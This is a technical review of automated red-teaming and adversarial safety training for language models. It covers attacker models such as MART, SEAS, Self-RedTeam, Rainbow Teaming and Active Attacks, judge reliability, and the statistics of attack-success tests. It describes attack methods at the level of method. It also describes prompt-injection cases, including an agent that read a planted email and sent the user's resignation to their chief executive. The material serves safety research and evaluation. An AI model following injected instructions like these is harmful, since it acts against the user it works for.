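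Repeated rounds make a shared judge more dangerous. If the reward model misses one kind of harm, a prompt that causes it counts as a failed attack, so the attacker is not updated to write more like it. Meanwhile, the harmful response can enter the target's training set. The helpfulness threshold is unlikely to stop it, because harmful answers often do what the prompt asks. The list of swear words in the earlier example scored 0.61 for helpfulness, which is above the threshold. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *TriPlay-RL* that such a closed loop may amplify a judge's errors over successive rounds.

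*DART* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the judge's accuracy matters. The team rebuilt MART on the smaller Llama-2-7B and ran it with different safety reward models as the judge. Human raters found violations in 34.3% of the starting model's responses. With a reward model that was right 55.8% of the time, the rate after training was 35%, so training had not reduced violations. With one that was right 65.3% of the time, the rate fell to 20%. The team had relabelled the better reward model's training data by hand, so its standard may also have been closer to the raters'.

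One way to test for the problem is to train with one judge and score with another. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this for Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model plays both attacker and target. WildGuard scored the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 86.4% to 48.9% when WildGuard was also the training judge, and to 44.1% when the training judge was a different classifier, Qwen3Guard. Three automated attacks scored by other judges also became less successful. The gains were therefore not specific to one classifier, although two classifiers can make the same mistakes.

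Their third argument is weaker. They say the system improved on every benchmark that has a predefined label for each prompt, such as XSTest. These labels specify whether a prompt deserves a refusal, but something must still judge whether the model refused. On one of these benchmarks, StrongReject, Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly less often after training.

### The loss of helpfulness

After four rounds of MART, the helpfulness score on 480 ordinary questions was 3% to 4% lower than after the first round. It barely changed on AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 general requests. This is a small loss for a method that added no harmless prompts to the target's safety training. Other models trained on refusals alone quickly began to refuse everything. The helpfulness threshold probably explains much of the difference, because it kept flat refusals out of the data.

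The helpfulness tests may also have missed some of the loss of helpfulness, because they contain ordinary requests and no harmless prompts written in the style of an attack. After its training, Gupta and colleagues' 8B model refused such prompts far more often than everyday questions. The helpfulness reward model was also one of the two filters, so the problem of a shared judge applies here too.

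### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

Two studies suggest that updating the attacker is worthwhile, although a fixed one would take less computation. Ge and colleagues tried an attacker that was not fine-tuned and only received examples of adversarial prompts in its input. It drew the fewest harmful responses of the methods they compared and made the target only slightly safer. Jiang and colleagues froze either the attacker or the target when choosing new training data, and concluded that both needed to be the latest versions.

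DART also changes what the models train on. Like MART, it fine-tunes the target on its own filtered responses, but it samples several responses to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if exactly one passes. With n samples and an acceptance rate of α, the chance of keeping a prompt is

n α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹.

For five samples, this is 41% at an acceptance rate of 20% but 0.05% at 90%. The rule is nearly the reverse of the all-five rule in the ThinkSafe comparison, which favoured easy prompts. DART also rejects new attacks that are too similar to those already in the attacker's training set.

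DART reduced the rate of violations found by human raters from 34.3% to 16%, compared with 20% for the rebuilt MART. Each of the two changes improved safety when used alone. Safety rose steadily over the rounds, and the researchers stopped when helpfulness dropped below that of the starting model, whereas MART ended when the attacker's successes ran out. The improvement was smaller when measured by the reward model (39%) than by people (53%), so using the same judge for both tasks does not always exaggerate the gain.

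### An attacker that stays ahead

When an attacker's success rate falls, either the target has become safer or the attacker has stopped finding effective prompts. Researchers can tell which by testing every version of the attacker against every version of the target. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this after three rounds of training on a Llama-3-8B model that had no special safety training. Its target also learns from its own responses, but through DPO, using one safe and one harmful response to the same prompt. On a fixed test, attack success fell from 62.2% before the first round to 21.4%, 11.0% and 7.0% after the three rounds. The next table gives attack success, in percent, for each pair of versions.

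| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| After round 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| After round 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
| After round 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

The original attacker's success rate fell from 54.9% against the original target to 3.1% against the final one, so the target clearly improved. But the attacker improved as well. The final target let through 7% of attacks on the fixed test but 74% of those from the newest attacker, from round three, which is higher than the original attacker's rate against the original target. The final target had trained on prompts from the round-two attacker, which still succeeded 24.9% of the time, but not on any from the round-three attacker.

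When the attacker and the target both started from Qwen2.5-3B, the newest attacker succeeded only 1.1% of the time against the newest target. Diao and colleagues present this as a consistent result in another model family, but the attacker was also much weaker. Its final version succeeded 57% of the time against the original target, compared with 95% for the Llama attacker. The same doubt applies to the 10.2% in MART's fourth round, which also depends on how good the attacker was.

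Repeating the rounds helped. Attack success on the fixed test was 7.0% after three separate updates, but 26.8% when Diao and colleagues pooled the data from all three rounds and trained the original target on it once. They think the separate updates worked better because each started from a stronger model. The source of the responses may also matter, because in each separate round the model trains on responses it has just written, while in a pooled update the original model trains on responses written by its later versions.

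Plain fine-tuning on the safe responses from the same data left attack success at 67.9% after one round and 32.9% after two, compared with 21.4% and 11.0% for DPO. The data mixture may partly explain this poor result. The first round combined 2,000 safety pairs with 7,000 general ones, and training on the general data alone made the model slightly less safe. MART, by contrast, halved violations in its first round by fine-tuning alone.

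DPO also avoided the rise in needless refusals. On 300 harmless prompts that imitate the style of attacks, the target refused less often after each round, with GPT-4 as the judge. *MTSA (2025)* similarly alternates updates, but for multi-turn conversations. After the first round, it builds the preference data by repeatedly sampling the target's own responses.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, found that the gains shrank even faster than in MART. They instructed a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to write the refusals, so the target did not train on its own outputs. The attacker made eight attempts at each of 100 new harmful goals and succeeded on a goal if any attempt worked. It succeeded on 73 goals before the target's first update and on 4 afterwards. Further training of the attacker raised this to 9, and the target's second update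 lowered it to 7. A difference of two goals in 100 is too small to show that the second round helped.

The second update made a much larger difference to an automated attack from outside the loop. By a rule-based judge's count, that attack's success rate fell from 100% to 96% after round one and 38% after round two. A language model judged that the starting target had already resisted most of these attacks, so the drop may overstate the reduction in harm. Still, the success rate of the attacker inside the loop can be a poor measure of how much a round has improved the target.

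### Training both sides by reinforcement learning

In MART, each model stays fixed while the researchers collect a batch of data. Reinforcement learning can instead update the models continuously.

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues have a single model alternate between attacker and target. The model rewrites a seed prompt as the attacker, then responds to the result as the target. It reasons privately before writing in both roles. The target gains reward for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one, while the attacker gets the opposite. Half of the 26,000 seed prompts are harmless, and the attacker also wins if it makes the target refuse one of these, which discourages the target from refusing everything.

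A result from game theory motivates the design. Suppose that whatever the target gains, the attacker loses, that a harmful response scores below zero for the target, and that a plain refusal scores exactly zero. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. At such a point:

1. The target's average score is at least zero, since it could get zero by always refusing.
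2. If some prompt gave the target a score below zero, the attacker could do better by always sending that prompt, so no such prompt exists.

The target would therefore respond to every possible prompt in a way the judge rates as safe. But training may never reach an equilibrium, and a real attacker may fail to find the prompts that would improve its score. The actual rewards also include extra terms, such as one for correct formatting. The theorem is a reason to let both sides adapt, but it does not show that a model trained this way is safe.

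Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B once against a fixed set of attacks and once with self-play, both times adding supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers to harmless prompts. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 74.2% to 50.5% with fixed attacks and to 37.2% with self-play. On a set of role-play attacks that users had shared online, the two methods did about equally well, at 10.4% and 10.6%. Self-play also uses about 50% more training samples, which may explain some of its advantage.

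Self-play alone made the model less helpful. Its score on AlpacaEval, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4o, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With the added fine-tuning, the score was 38.1%, but attack success on WildJailbreak was 10 points higher than with self-play alone. Llama-3.1-8B's AlpacaEval score fell even with the fine-tuning, from 24.7% to 21.4%.

TriPlay-RL uses separate models for the attacker, target and judge, and trains all three in turn, starting from the same Qwen3 model. The target learns from its own responses, which score −1 if they are harmful, 0 if they simply refuse and +1 if they are safe and offer useful guidance. The judge learns from the majority vote of several other models. Over ten rounds, attack success against Qwen3-14B fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, a safety test based on regulations and company policies, and from 31.5%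 to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. Scores on mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following changed by at most a point.

Training made the judges more accurate, but the 4B judge remained unreliable. Its accuracy at sorting responses into the three categories rose from 48.2% to 56.2%, while the 14B judge's rose from 97.0% to 98.2%. The smallest target therefore received many wrong rewards, though attacks on it also became less successful over the rounds. The test included only responses that different models labeled the same way, which probably removed the most doubtful ones.

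### Forgetting and loss of variety

Each round's data reflects the attacks that work at the time, so a model could lose its defence against older ones. The results from Diao and colleagues show no sign of this. Every older attacker became less successful each time the target was updated, and MART's violation rates on both fixed tests also fell in every round. However, these averages could hide a kind of attack that became more successful. Later attackers also develop from earlier ones, so training on their prompts may reinforce the old defences. In TriPlay-RL, attack success sometimes rose between rounds before continuing to fall, which could reflect forgetting or noise.

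Wang and colleagues guard against forgetting by restarting from the original target model in every round and training it on a stored collection of successful attacks. They do not report a comparison with continuing from the latest version, so the benefit of restarting is unknown. Another option is to replay old examples during later training, which *Be Your Own Red Teamer* combines with a model that attacks itself.

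There is stronger evidence that attackers lose variety. An attacker rewarded for every success tends to find one tactic and repeat it. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed target, 86.3% of its prompts used the same tactic. Against a target that kept learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, because each one stopped working once the target learned to resist it.

Tan and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of directly penalizing repetition. They scored the variety of the prompts, with higher scores for prompts that were less similar to each other. They tested each attacker on two models, one much easier to attack than the other.

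| Attacker's training | Variety | Success against Nemotron-Nano-8B | Success against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning target and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Learning target only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The least varied attacker did best against the weaker model and almost never succeeded against the stronger one. A developer who judged attackers only by their success against the weaker model would choose the one least useful for training. Training the attacker against a target that was also learning preserved more variety than the penalty did, which is an argument for updating both models even when the current attacker still works well.

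The target's own responses can also become less varied, because of how developers sample them. At a temperature T below 1, a model chooses likely words more often than its probabilities imply, and the odds between two words are raised to the power 1/T. Ge and colleagues normally sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Suppose that a single word decides between two acceptable refusals, that the model starts out preferring one by 3 to 1, and that each round of training reproduces the sampled proportions exactly. The odds after k rounds are

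3^(1/0.7ᵏ),

which is about 5 to 1 after one round and 97 to 1 after four. The judge accepts both refusals, so the filter does nothing to prevent this. Real fine-tuning does not copy the proportions so exactly, and the varied temperatures in MART's last round would have slowed the effect. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this source of narrowing, at the cost of more poor responses for the judge to filter out.

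## Testing on attacks the training did not include

When an attacker's success rate falls inside a training loop, the attacker may simply be weak, so developers also need tests from outside the loop. They can use held-out prompts from the same source, another benchmark, an attack method that the training did not use, or an attack re-run against the finished model. These are listed by how much a good score can show, from least to most. Later tests are not always harder, because a re-run attack can be easier to resist than a well-chosen set of fixed prompts if the attacker is weak.

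Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, tested one model in all four ways. Their attack fills a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm, such as criminal planning, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. At each step, a language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to suit another. A judge then compares the target model's responses to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the one that drew the more harmful response stays in the cell. After 2,000 steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, one of Meta's safety-trained chat models, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew harmful responses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that the method also helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

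The researchers built 15 of these grids, fine-tuned the model on refusals of the 1,200 prompts in 12 of them, and kept the 300 prompts in the other three for testing. The experiment shows how well a broad set of prompts can protect a model, and how much the result depends on the test. It is not evidence about self-generated responses, because the refusals came from the larger Llama 2-chat 70B. The table gives attack success in percent.

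| Test | Judge | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | GPT-4 | 92 | 0.3 |
| Held-out prompts | Llama Guard | 95 | 0.7 |
| PAIR, a different attack method | Llama Guard | 14 | 0 |
| Re-run Rainbow Teaming attack | GPT-4 | 92 | 39 |

### Held-out prompts from the same source

GPT-4 judged that only one of the 300 held-out prompts drew a harmful response from the fine-tuned model, so the model had not simply memorised its training prompts. But the held-out prompts were new wordings of kinds of attack already in the training data. All 15 grids cover the same 100 combinations of harm and style, so each combination in the test had appeared 12 times in training.

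The prompts also came from a search against the model before fine-tuning. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, built using the model under test, from transfer attacks, built using a different model. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the old prompts become transfer attacks, and that alone can make them fail more often. Samvelyan and colleagues found that prompts built against Llama 2-chat 7B worked 95% of the time on that model and between 48% and 67% of the time on four others, counting a success if any of four responses was harmful. A fine-tuned model is much closer to its original than the other four are to Llama 2-chat 7B, so this effect probably explains little of the fall to 0.3%. A developer could measure the effect by testing a copy fine-tuned only on harmless prompts, like the control that Gupta and colleagues trained.

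### Another benchmark

A good score on a benchmark built by other people is evidence that the protection does not depend on one source's style. Such a benchmark can also reveal a loss, as WildGuardMix did for one of Gupta and colleagues' models.

It is harder to measure the effect of fine-tuning on a benchmark where the model already does well. On a set of harmful prompts from Anthropic, fine-tuning raised Llama 2-chat 7B's average safety score, assigned by a reward model, only from 0.883 to 0.897. Meta had used the same dataset in the model's original safety training, so the score had little room to rise and the prompts were not really new.

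A model can also score well because the test prompts were developed against a different model. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search against Mistral 7B, another small chat model, and found prompts that worked on it 96% of the time. The same prompts worked on Llama 2-chat 7B only 1% of the time, even before its extra fine-tuning. But a search aimed at Llama 2-chat 7B produced prompts that worked 95% of the time, so a developer who tested that model only on the Mistral prompts would have wrongly thought it nearly immune.

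### An attack method absent from training

The fine-tuning did not include PAIR, the automated attack that Shah and colleagues also used. PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to 0% after the fine-tuning. This is better evidence of broad protection than the results on held-out prompts, because PAIR generates prompts by a different procedure from the one used for the training prompts.

However, PAIR had succeeded only 14% of the time on the original model, so stopping it is a much smaller achievement than stopping an attack that succeeds 92% of the time. PAIR and Rainbow Teaming may also produce similar prompts. Both have a language model rephrase requests in ordinary prose, and the 14% figure matches a run in which PAIR wrote its prompts with Llama 2 70B, the same model Rainbow Teaming used. Before relying on such a test, a developer should check that the new method worked well on the original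 model and that its prompts differ from the training prompts.

### A re-run attack on the finished model

When Samvelyan and colleagues repeated the whole search against the fine-tuned model, 39% of the resulting prompts drew harmful responses, down from 92% for the same search before fine-tuning. The 39% measures how much of the grid a search of 2,000 steps can fill with working prompts, and a longer search might fill more. The 0.3% measures something different, which is how often an old prompt still works.

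The fine-tuning clearly made the model harder to attack, but the search still found prompts that worked for about 39 of the 100 combinations of harm and style. These new prompts covered the same kinds of harm and the same styles as the training prompts. The model had learned to refuse most wordings that the old searches produced, but had not learned to recognise harm reliably, even in the categories it had trained on.

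Re-running an attack can prove that working prompts exist but not that none do, because a different attacker might find prompts that this one missed within its budget. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares human testers with GPT-Red, an attacker the company trained by reinforcement learning. In the same scenarios, the human testers found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 13% of cases and GPT-Red found one in 84%.

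A new search for attacks can also do worse than reusing old prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks did worse than fixed ones in 8 of 24 cases. Real attackers can try both, so a tester should count a success by either. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the paper on OpenAI's attacker, notes recent findings that defences which stop known attacks remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to those defences.

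### How much a low success rate rules out

One success in 300 prompts is a measured rate of 0.33%, but the true rate could be several times higher. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the rate p at which a test would produce one success or none only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300 p (1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.025

The first term is the chance of no successes and the second is the chance of exactly one. The solution is about 1.8%. If no prompt succeeds, the limit is roughly 3.7/n for n prompts. PAIR's 0% is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as 3.6%, if it was measured on the 100 requests in the benchmark the researchers used. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts without a success.

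These limits assume that the prompts are independent, and the prompts in a Rainbow Teaming grid are not. The search makes each new prompt by rewriting an existing one, so a trick that works spreads from cell to cell, and a model that learns to resist the trick will resist many prompts at once. The researchers discarded rewrites that were too similar to the original, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A standard correction replaces the number of prompts n with

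effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) ρ]

where m is the number of prompts in each related group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. If ρ were 0.05, the three test grids of 100 prompts would carry about as much information as 50 independent prompts. With 50 prompts, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of 7%.

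The interval does not account for the judge's errors. On a sample of 100 responses, GPT-4 agreed with human labels 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, while people agreed with each other 83% of the time. If a judge missed half of the harmful responses to the test prompts, their true rate would be about twice the measured rate.

More prompts and better judges would narrow the uncertainty only for prompts from this source. No interval based on the 300 old prompts could have predicted the 39%, because the new search produced a different distribution of prompts.

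### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table applies this to the measured rate of 0.33% and to the upper limit of 1.8%.

| Attempts | If each succeeds 0.33% of the time | If each succeeds 1.8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.8% |
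| 10 | 3.3% | 17% |
| 100 | 28% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Real prompts differ in how often they work, which changes the calculation. Suppose one of 300 prompts always works and the others never do. The single-attempt rate is again 0.33%, but an attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times still has only a 0.33% chance of success. An attacker who tries a different prompt each time will find the working one within 300 attempts. A tester therefore has to state whether the attempts repeat a prompt or use new ones.

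Sampling temperature also affects test results. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled many responses to each of 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate for a single attempt barely changed except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, success rates varied much more between prompts, and more prompts worked only some of the time. Repeated attempts help an attacker most with these prompts. Two tests can therefore find similar success rates for single attempts but very different rates for a hundred attempts.

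Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a judge will raise at least one false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 safe responses 63% of the time. When a test allows many attempts, people should check the responses that the judge counts as successful attacks.

### Results from deployed systems

Most published results from deployed systems concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that a model reads while working for someone else. The safe response is to ignore the hidden instructions and finish the user's task. These results are useful for comparing tests, but they are only indirect evidence about how well models refuse harmful requests.

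Google's fine-tuning of Gemini comes closest to training on self-generated responses. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that the developers generated target responses with an added warning, filtered them, and kept them close to the model's own outputs. After fine-tuning, the success rate of old attacks fell from 92% to 18%. When the developers re-ran the attack algorithms against the fine-tuned model, the success rate was still 53.6% in an email task that was part of the training, and 94.6% in a calendar task that was not. Training and testing used the same algorithms, so the protection was nearly absent on an unfamiliar task even without a new kind of attack.

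*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google expands each newly discovered attack into many synthetic variants. Google splits these into training and validation sets to retrain its machine-learning defences, and it also uses synthetic data to train Gemini itself. Validation on variants of known attacks is a test on held-out prompts from the same source, so it is weak evidence of protection against new kinds of attack. Google also simulates attacks on products such as Gmail with and without each new defence, which is a fair way to isolate that defence's effect. Gavish reports that training Gemini made attacks less successful but gives no rates.

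OpenAI uses a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read pages and take actions for a user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that tries each injection on a simulated agent, sees the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before submitting it. One attack placed an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, giving priority to attacks that still worked. The account does not specify whose responses served as training targets, and it gives no success rates, so it is not evidence of how much the loop helps.

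OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and published figures in 2026. The training used reinforcement learning, so there were no separate target responses. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some datasets and all agentic coding tasks from training. The table combines their results with one from OpenAI.

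| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Human-written attacks from a 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections, sent as user messages | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red re-run in the competition's scenarios | under 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and the datasets and tasks left out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The same model can look almost perfect or fail nearly half the time, depending on the test. The competition attacks are the least informative, since people wrote them for earlier models. The re-run attack succeeded less often than the strongest fixed attacks, probably because Wallace and colleagues had selected those for their high success rates. They also averaged the re-run attack's success rate over attempts, so the chance that at least one of several attempts works could be well above 4%. Some failures may not be real, because label errors and ambiguous cases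 prevent any model from scoring 100% on some of the tests.

GPT-Red also generated most of these attacks, so they are weak evidence about other attackers. For its next model, OpenAI added tests with attackers that it had not used in training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half of the fixed jailbreak prompts came from such an attacker. In a separate test, other attackers conversed with the model and adjusted to its answers, and the model passed only if it avoided unsafe help in all of a given number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which is good evidence that the protection covers more than the training attacks.

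The results for prompt injection again depend on who wrote the attacks and how many attempts the attacker had. On OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, GPT-6 Astra failed to resist 0.21% of attempts. Gray Swan, an outside company, tested it on 1,810 attacks selected from its own prompt-injection contests and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That chance cannot be more than 15 times the average chance per attempt, so Gray Swan's attacks must have worked at least 0.57% of the time on average, nearly three times the rate on OpenAI's test. The rest of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5% comes from allowing 15 attempts.

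### A test protocol

A developer can combine these tests in four steps:

1. **Use separate judges.** One judge should filter the training responses and another should score the tests, since a shared judge overstated MART's gain. People should label a sample of the test responses, including some that the judge passed. For attacks on cybersecurity topics, an automatic classifier counted every Rainbow Teaming prompt as a success, while human experts counted between 80% and 94%.

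2. **Withhold whole types of attack.** Before training, set aside some attack styles, attack methods and tasks completely. Keep prompts that an attacker developed from one another on the same side of the split. Check that the withheld attacks work on the original model, and report the number of successes and prompts along with the percentage.

3. **Re-run attacks with a stated budget.** Attack the original and the fine-tuned model with the same number of requests, attempts per request and search steps, and state what the attacker can see, such as the model's reasoning. Include at least one attacker that the training did not use, and count successes by old prompts as well as new ones. A useful result would read: "With up to 50 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 12 of 100 requests, down from 70." If the requests are independent, the 95% interval for the new rate is 6% to 20%.

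4. **Measure over-refusal.** Test harmless prompts written in the same styles as the attacks, including the withheld styles. For an agent that reads outside material, also measure how often it finishes the user's task, both with and without an attack.

A developer who can run only one test beyond held-out prompts should usually re-run the attack on the fine-tuned model. In both the Rainbow Teaming and Gemini experiments, doing so revealed weaknesses that the old prompts had missed.

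## How the variety of training prompts affects protection

How far the protection extends depends partly on which attacks the training prompts cover. If a developer fine-tunes a target model on its refusals of 1,000 prompts that all ask, in slightly different words, where a stranger lives, the model gets little practice at refusing to help with fraud. Automated attackers tend to produce repetitive sets like this unless something forces them to vary their prompts.

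### Why an attacker repeats itself

Let p(x) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, and r(x) the chance that x draws a harmful response. Training an attacker only for success means maximising

Σ p(x) r(x).

The success rate of a mixture of prompts is a weighted average of the individual prompts' success rates, so it cannot exceed the best prompt's rate. If three prompts succeed 95%, 90% and 85% of the time, using them equally often gives a 90% success rate, while using only the first gives 95%.

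Training also favours whatever the attacker finds first. In a simple attacker with one adjustable score for each kind of prompt, an average update changes that score in proportion to

p(x) [r(x) − r̄],

where r̄ is the attacker's overall success rate. Suppose 9% of its prompts are of kind A, 1% are of kind B, and the rest always fail. A and B both succeed 95% of the time, but A's score rises nine times as fast because the attacker uses it nine times as often. B gets rarer relative to A even though it works just as well.

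Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case of repetitive prompts in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. They trained an attacker against Google's Gemma-2b-it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. The attacker succeeded 98% of the time by writing almost the same prompt over and over. Its prompts failed every time on nine of ten other models.

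Researchers often also reward the attacker for novelty to keep it from settling on a few kinds of prompt, but *SEMA-Auto* (2026) lists later reports of attackers that still did so. *PIPETTE* (2026), which deals with prompt injection, found that rewarding varied wording does not stop an attacker from reusing the same strategy.

### Sampling prompts in proportion to their reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues used a different objective, a *generative flow network* or GFlowNet. It trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so two equally good prompts should appear equally often. The reward is

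R(x) = exp( h(x) / β ) · q(x)^(1/γ)

where h(x) is the average log-probability that a classifier gives to the target's response being harmful, q(x) is the probability of the prompt under an ordinary language model, and β and γ set the weight of each part. The loss for a prompt is

loss = [ log Z + log p(x) − log R(x) ]²

where Z is a constant learned during training. The loss is zero for every prompt only when p(x) = R(x)/Z.

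The factor q(x) keeps the prompts readable, but it strongly favours short, common phrasings. In one of the paper's examples, two prompts have nearly the same harm score, but the longer one's log q(x) is 57 nats lower. An attacker that matched the reward exactly would almost never write the longer prompt. The researchers therefore save every prompt that passes a threshold on both harm and readability, then retrain the attacker on the saved prompts with equal weight. This second stage raised the attacker's success rate against Gemma-2b-it from 12% to 85%.

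Gemma-2b-it was instructed to refuse 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers, and a separate copy of the model was fine-tuned on each attacker's prompts and the resulting refusals. The copy trained on the two-stage attacker's prompts gave harmful responses to 3.75% of that attacker's prompts, compared with 81% to 92% for the other copies.

The experiment barely tested Lee, Kim and colleagues' conclusion that this copy was also robust to other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The REINFORCE attacker and one with a novelty bonus had a success rate of zero against all six copies, whatever the training prompts, and the attacker with the bonus had never worked on the original model either. Better evidence comes from an attacker that was only given a few example prompts in its input. It succeeded 1.7% of the time against this copy and 15% to 18.5% against most of the others.

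### Active Attacks

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that GFlowNet attackers still concentrate on easy targets. The examples they show from one such attacker nearly all ask how to find where somebody lives. Their remedy is to keep removing the weaknesses that the attacker has already found:

1. Train a GFlowNet attacker against the target for 1,000 steps, and save the prompts that draw harmful responses.
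2. Have the target write refusals of all the saved prompts under a refusal instruction, and fine-tune it on them.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting state, clear its memory of successful prompts, and train it against the updated target.
4. After 5,000 steps in total, train a new attacker on the saved prompts from every stage, sample 1,024 prompts from it, and fine-tune the target on its refusals of those.

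As in Self-RedTeam, continuing to train the target pushes the attacker towards new prompts. The reset stops the attacker from reusing its earlier strategies. Pooling the prompts keeps the final training from depending too much on the latest ones, although *SEAS* (Diao et al.) found that training on pooled data worked worse than separate updates. The extra fine-tuning added only 6% to the training time.

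Yun and colleagues compared six attackers on four small chat models, using 1,024 training prompts from each attacker. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four models, for the four attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Each row is a source of training prompts, and each column is an attacker used for testing.

| Training prompts | REINFORCE | Novelty bonus | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
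|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 81.5 | 96.6 | 88.8 |
| REINFORCE | 0.0 | 17.0 | 37.2 | 55.0 |
| Novelty bonus | 13.4 | 0.0 | 39.2 | 48.5 |
| GFlowNet | 6.6 | 16.4 | 2.1 | 28.1 |
| Active Attacks | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Training on any attacker's prompts protected the target well against that attacker. The REINFORCE prompts stopped REINFORCE completely but left the target vulnerable to more than half of the Active Attacks prompts. Only the Active Attacks prompts gave strong protection against all four attackers.

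The paper's headline comparison uses Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. After training on GFlowNet prompts, the model still gave harmful responses to 31.28% of Active Attacks prompts. After training on Active Attacks prompts, it gave harmful responses to 0.07% of GFlowNet prompts. The abstract presents this as a gain of more than 400 times, but that ratio depends on a very small denominator, and on Gemma-3-4B it is about 40. The 31% rate is also uncertain because its standard deviation over three runs was 26 points. The direction of the result is more reliable, because all four models gave harmful responses to between 24% and 31% of Active Attacks prompts after GFlowNet training.

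The average defence rate, the share of prompts that draw no harmful response, was 91.0% after training on GFlowNet prompts and 99.7% after training on Active Attacks prompts. Those averages include two weak attackers whose prompts the untrained models already resisted about 98% of the time. Without them, the averages are 86.7% and 99.7%.

These results weaken the earlier claim that GFlowNet prompts protect against other learned attackers. Training on those prompts helped a great deal, but the attacker with the novelty bonus still succeeded 16.4% of the time. On Gemma-3-4B it succeeded 33.3% of the time, and the reported spread is what we would see if all prompts failed in two runs and all succeeded in the third. An attacker that repeats itself produces this kind of all-or-nothing result because 1,024 near-copies of a prompt test little more than one prompt would.

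The Active Attacks prompts also protected larger models. Yun and colleagues collected prompts against Qwen2.5-1.5B and used them to fine-tune nine other models. Qwen2.5-14B had a defence rate of 61.9% with GFlowNet prompts and 98.0% with Active Attacks prompts, and Llama-3.3-70B had 70.5% and 99.3%. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception to this gap, with over 99% for both sets. On Qwen2.5-14B, the GFlowNet prompts gave less protection than prompts from the few-example attacker, which gave 76.4%. The test prompts also came from attacks on the small model, so these results don't show how well the larger models would resist an attacker trained against them.

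### Other explanations for the protection

The four learned attackers are similar. All start from the same small language model, train on the same two collections of harmful prompts, and are rewarded by the same classifier. Their prompts are at most 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for role play or other framing. Active Attacks broadens the range of harms in the training data, but it provides almost no evidence about protection against unfamiliar types of attack.

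The test prompts came from attackers trained before the final fine-tuning, so the near-perfect defence rates do not measure how well the final model resists attackers trained against it. The variety of the collected prompts kept growing over about five stages, which means that new attackers kept finding weaknesses in targets that had already been fine-tuned. This is a reason to expect that an attacker trained against the final model would also find some.

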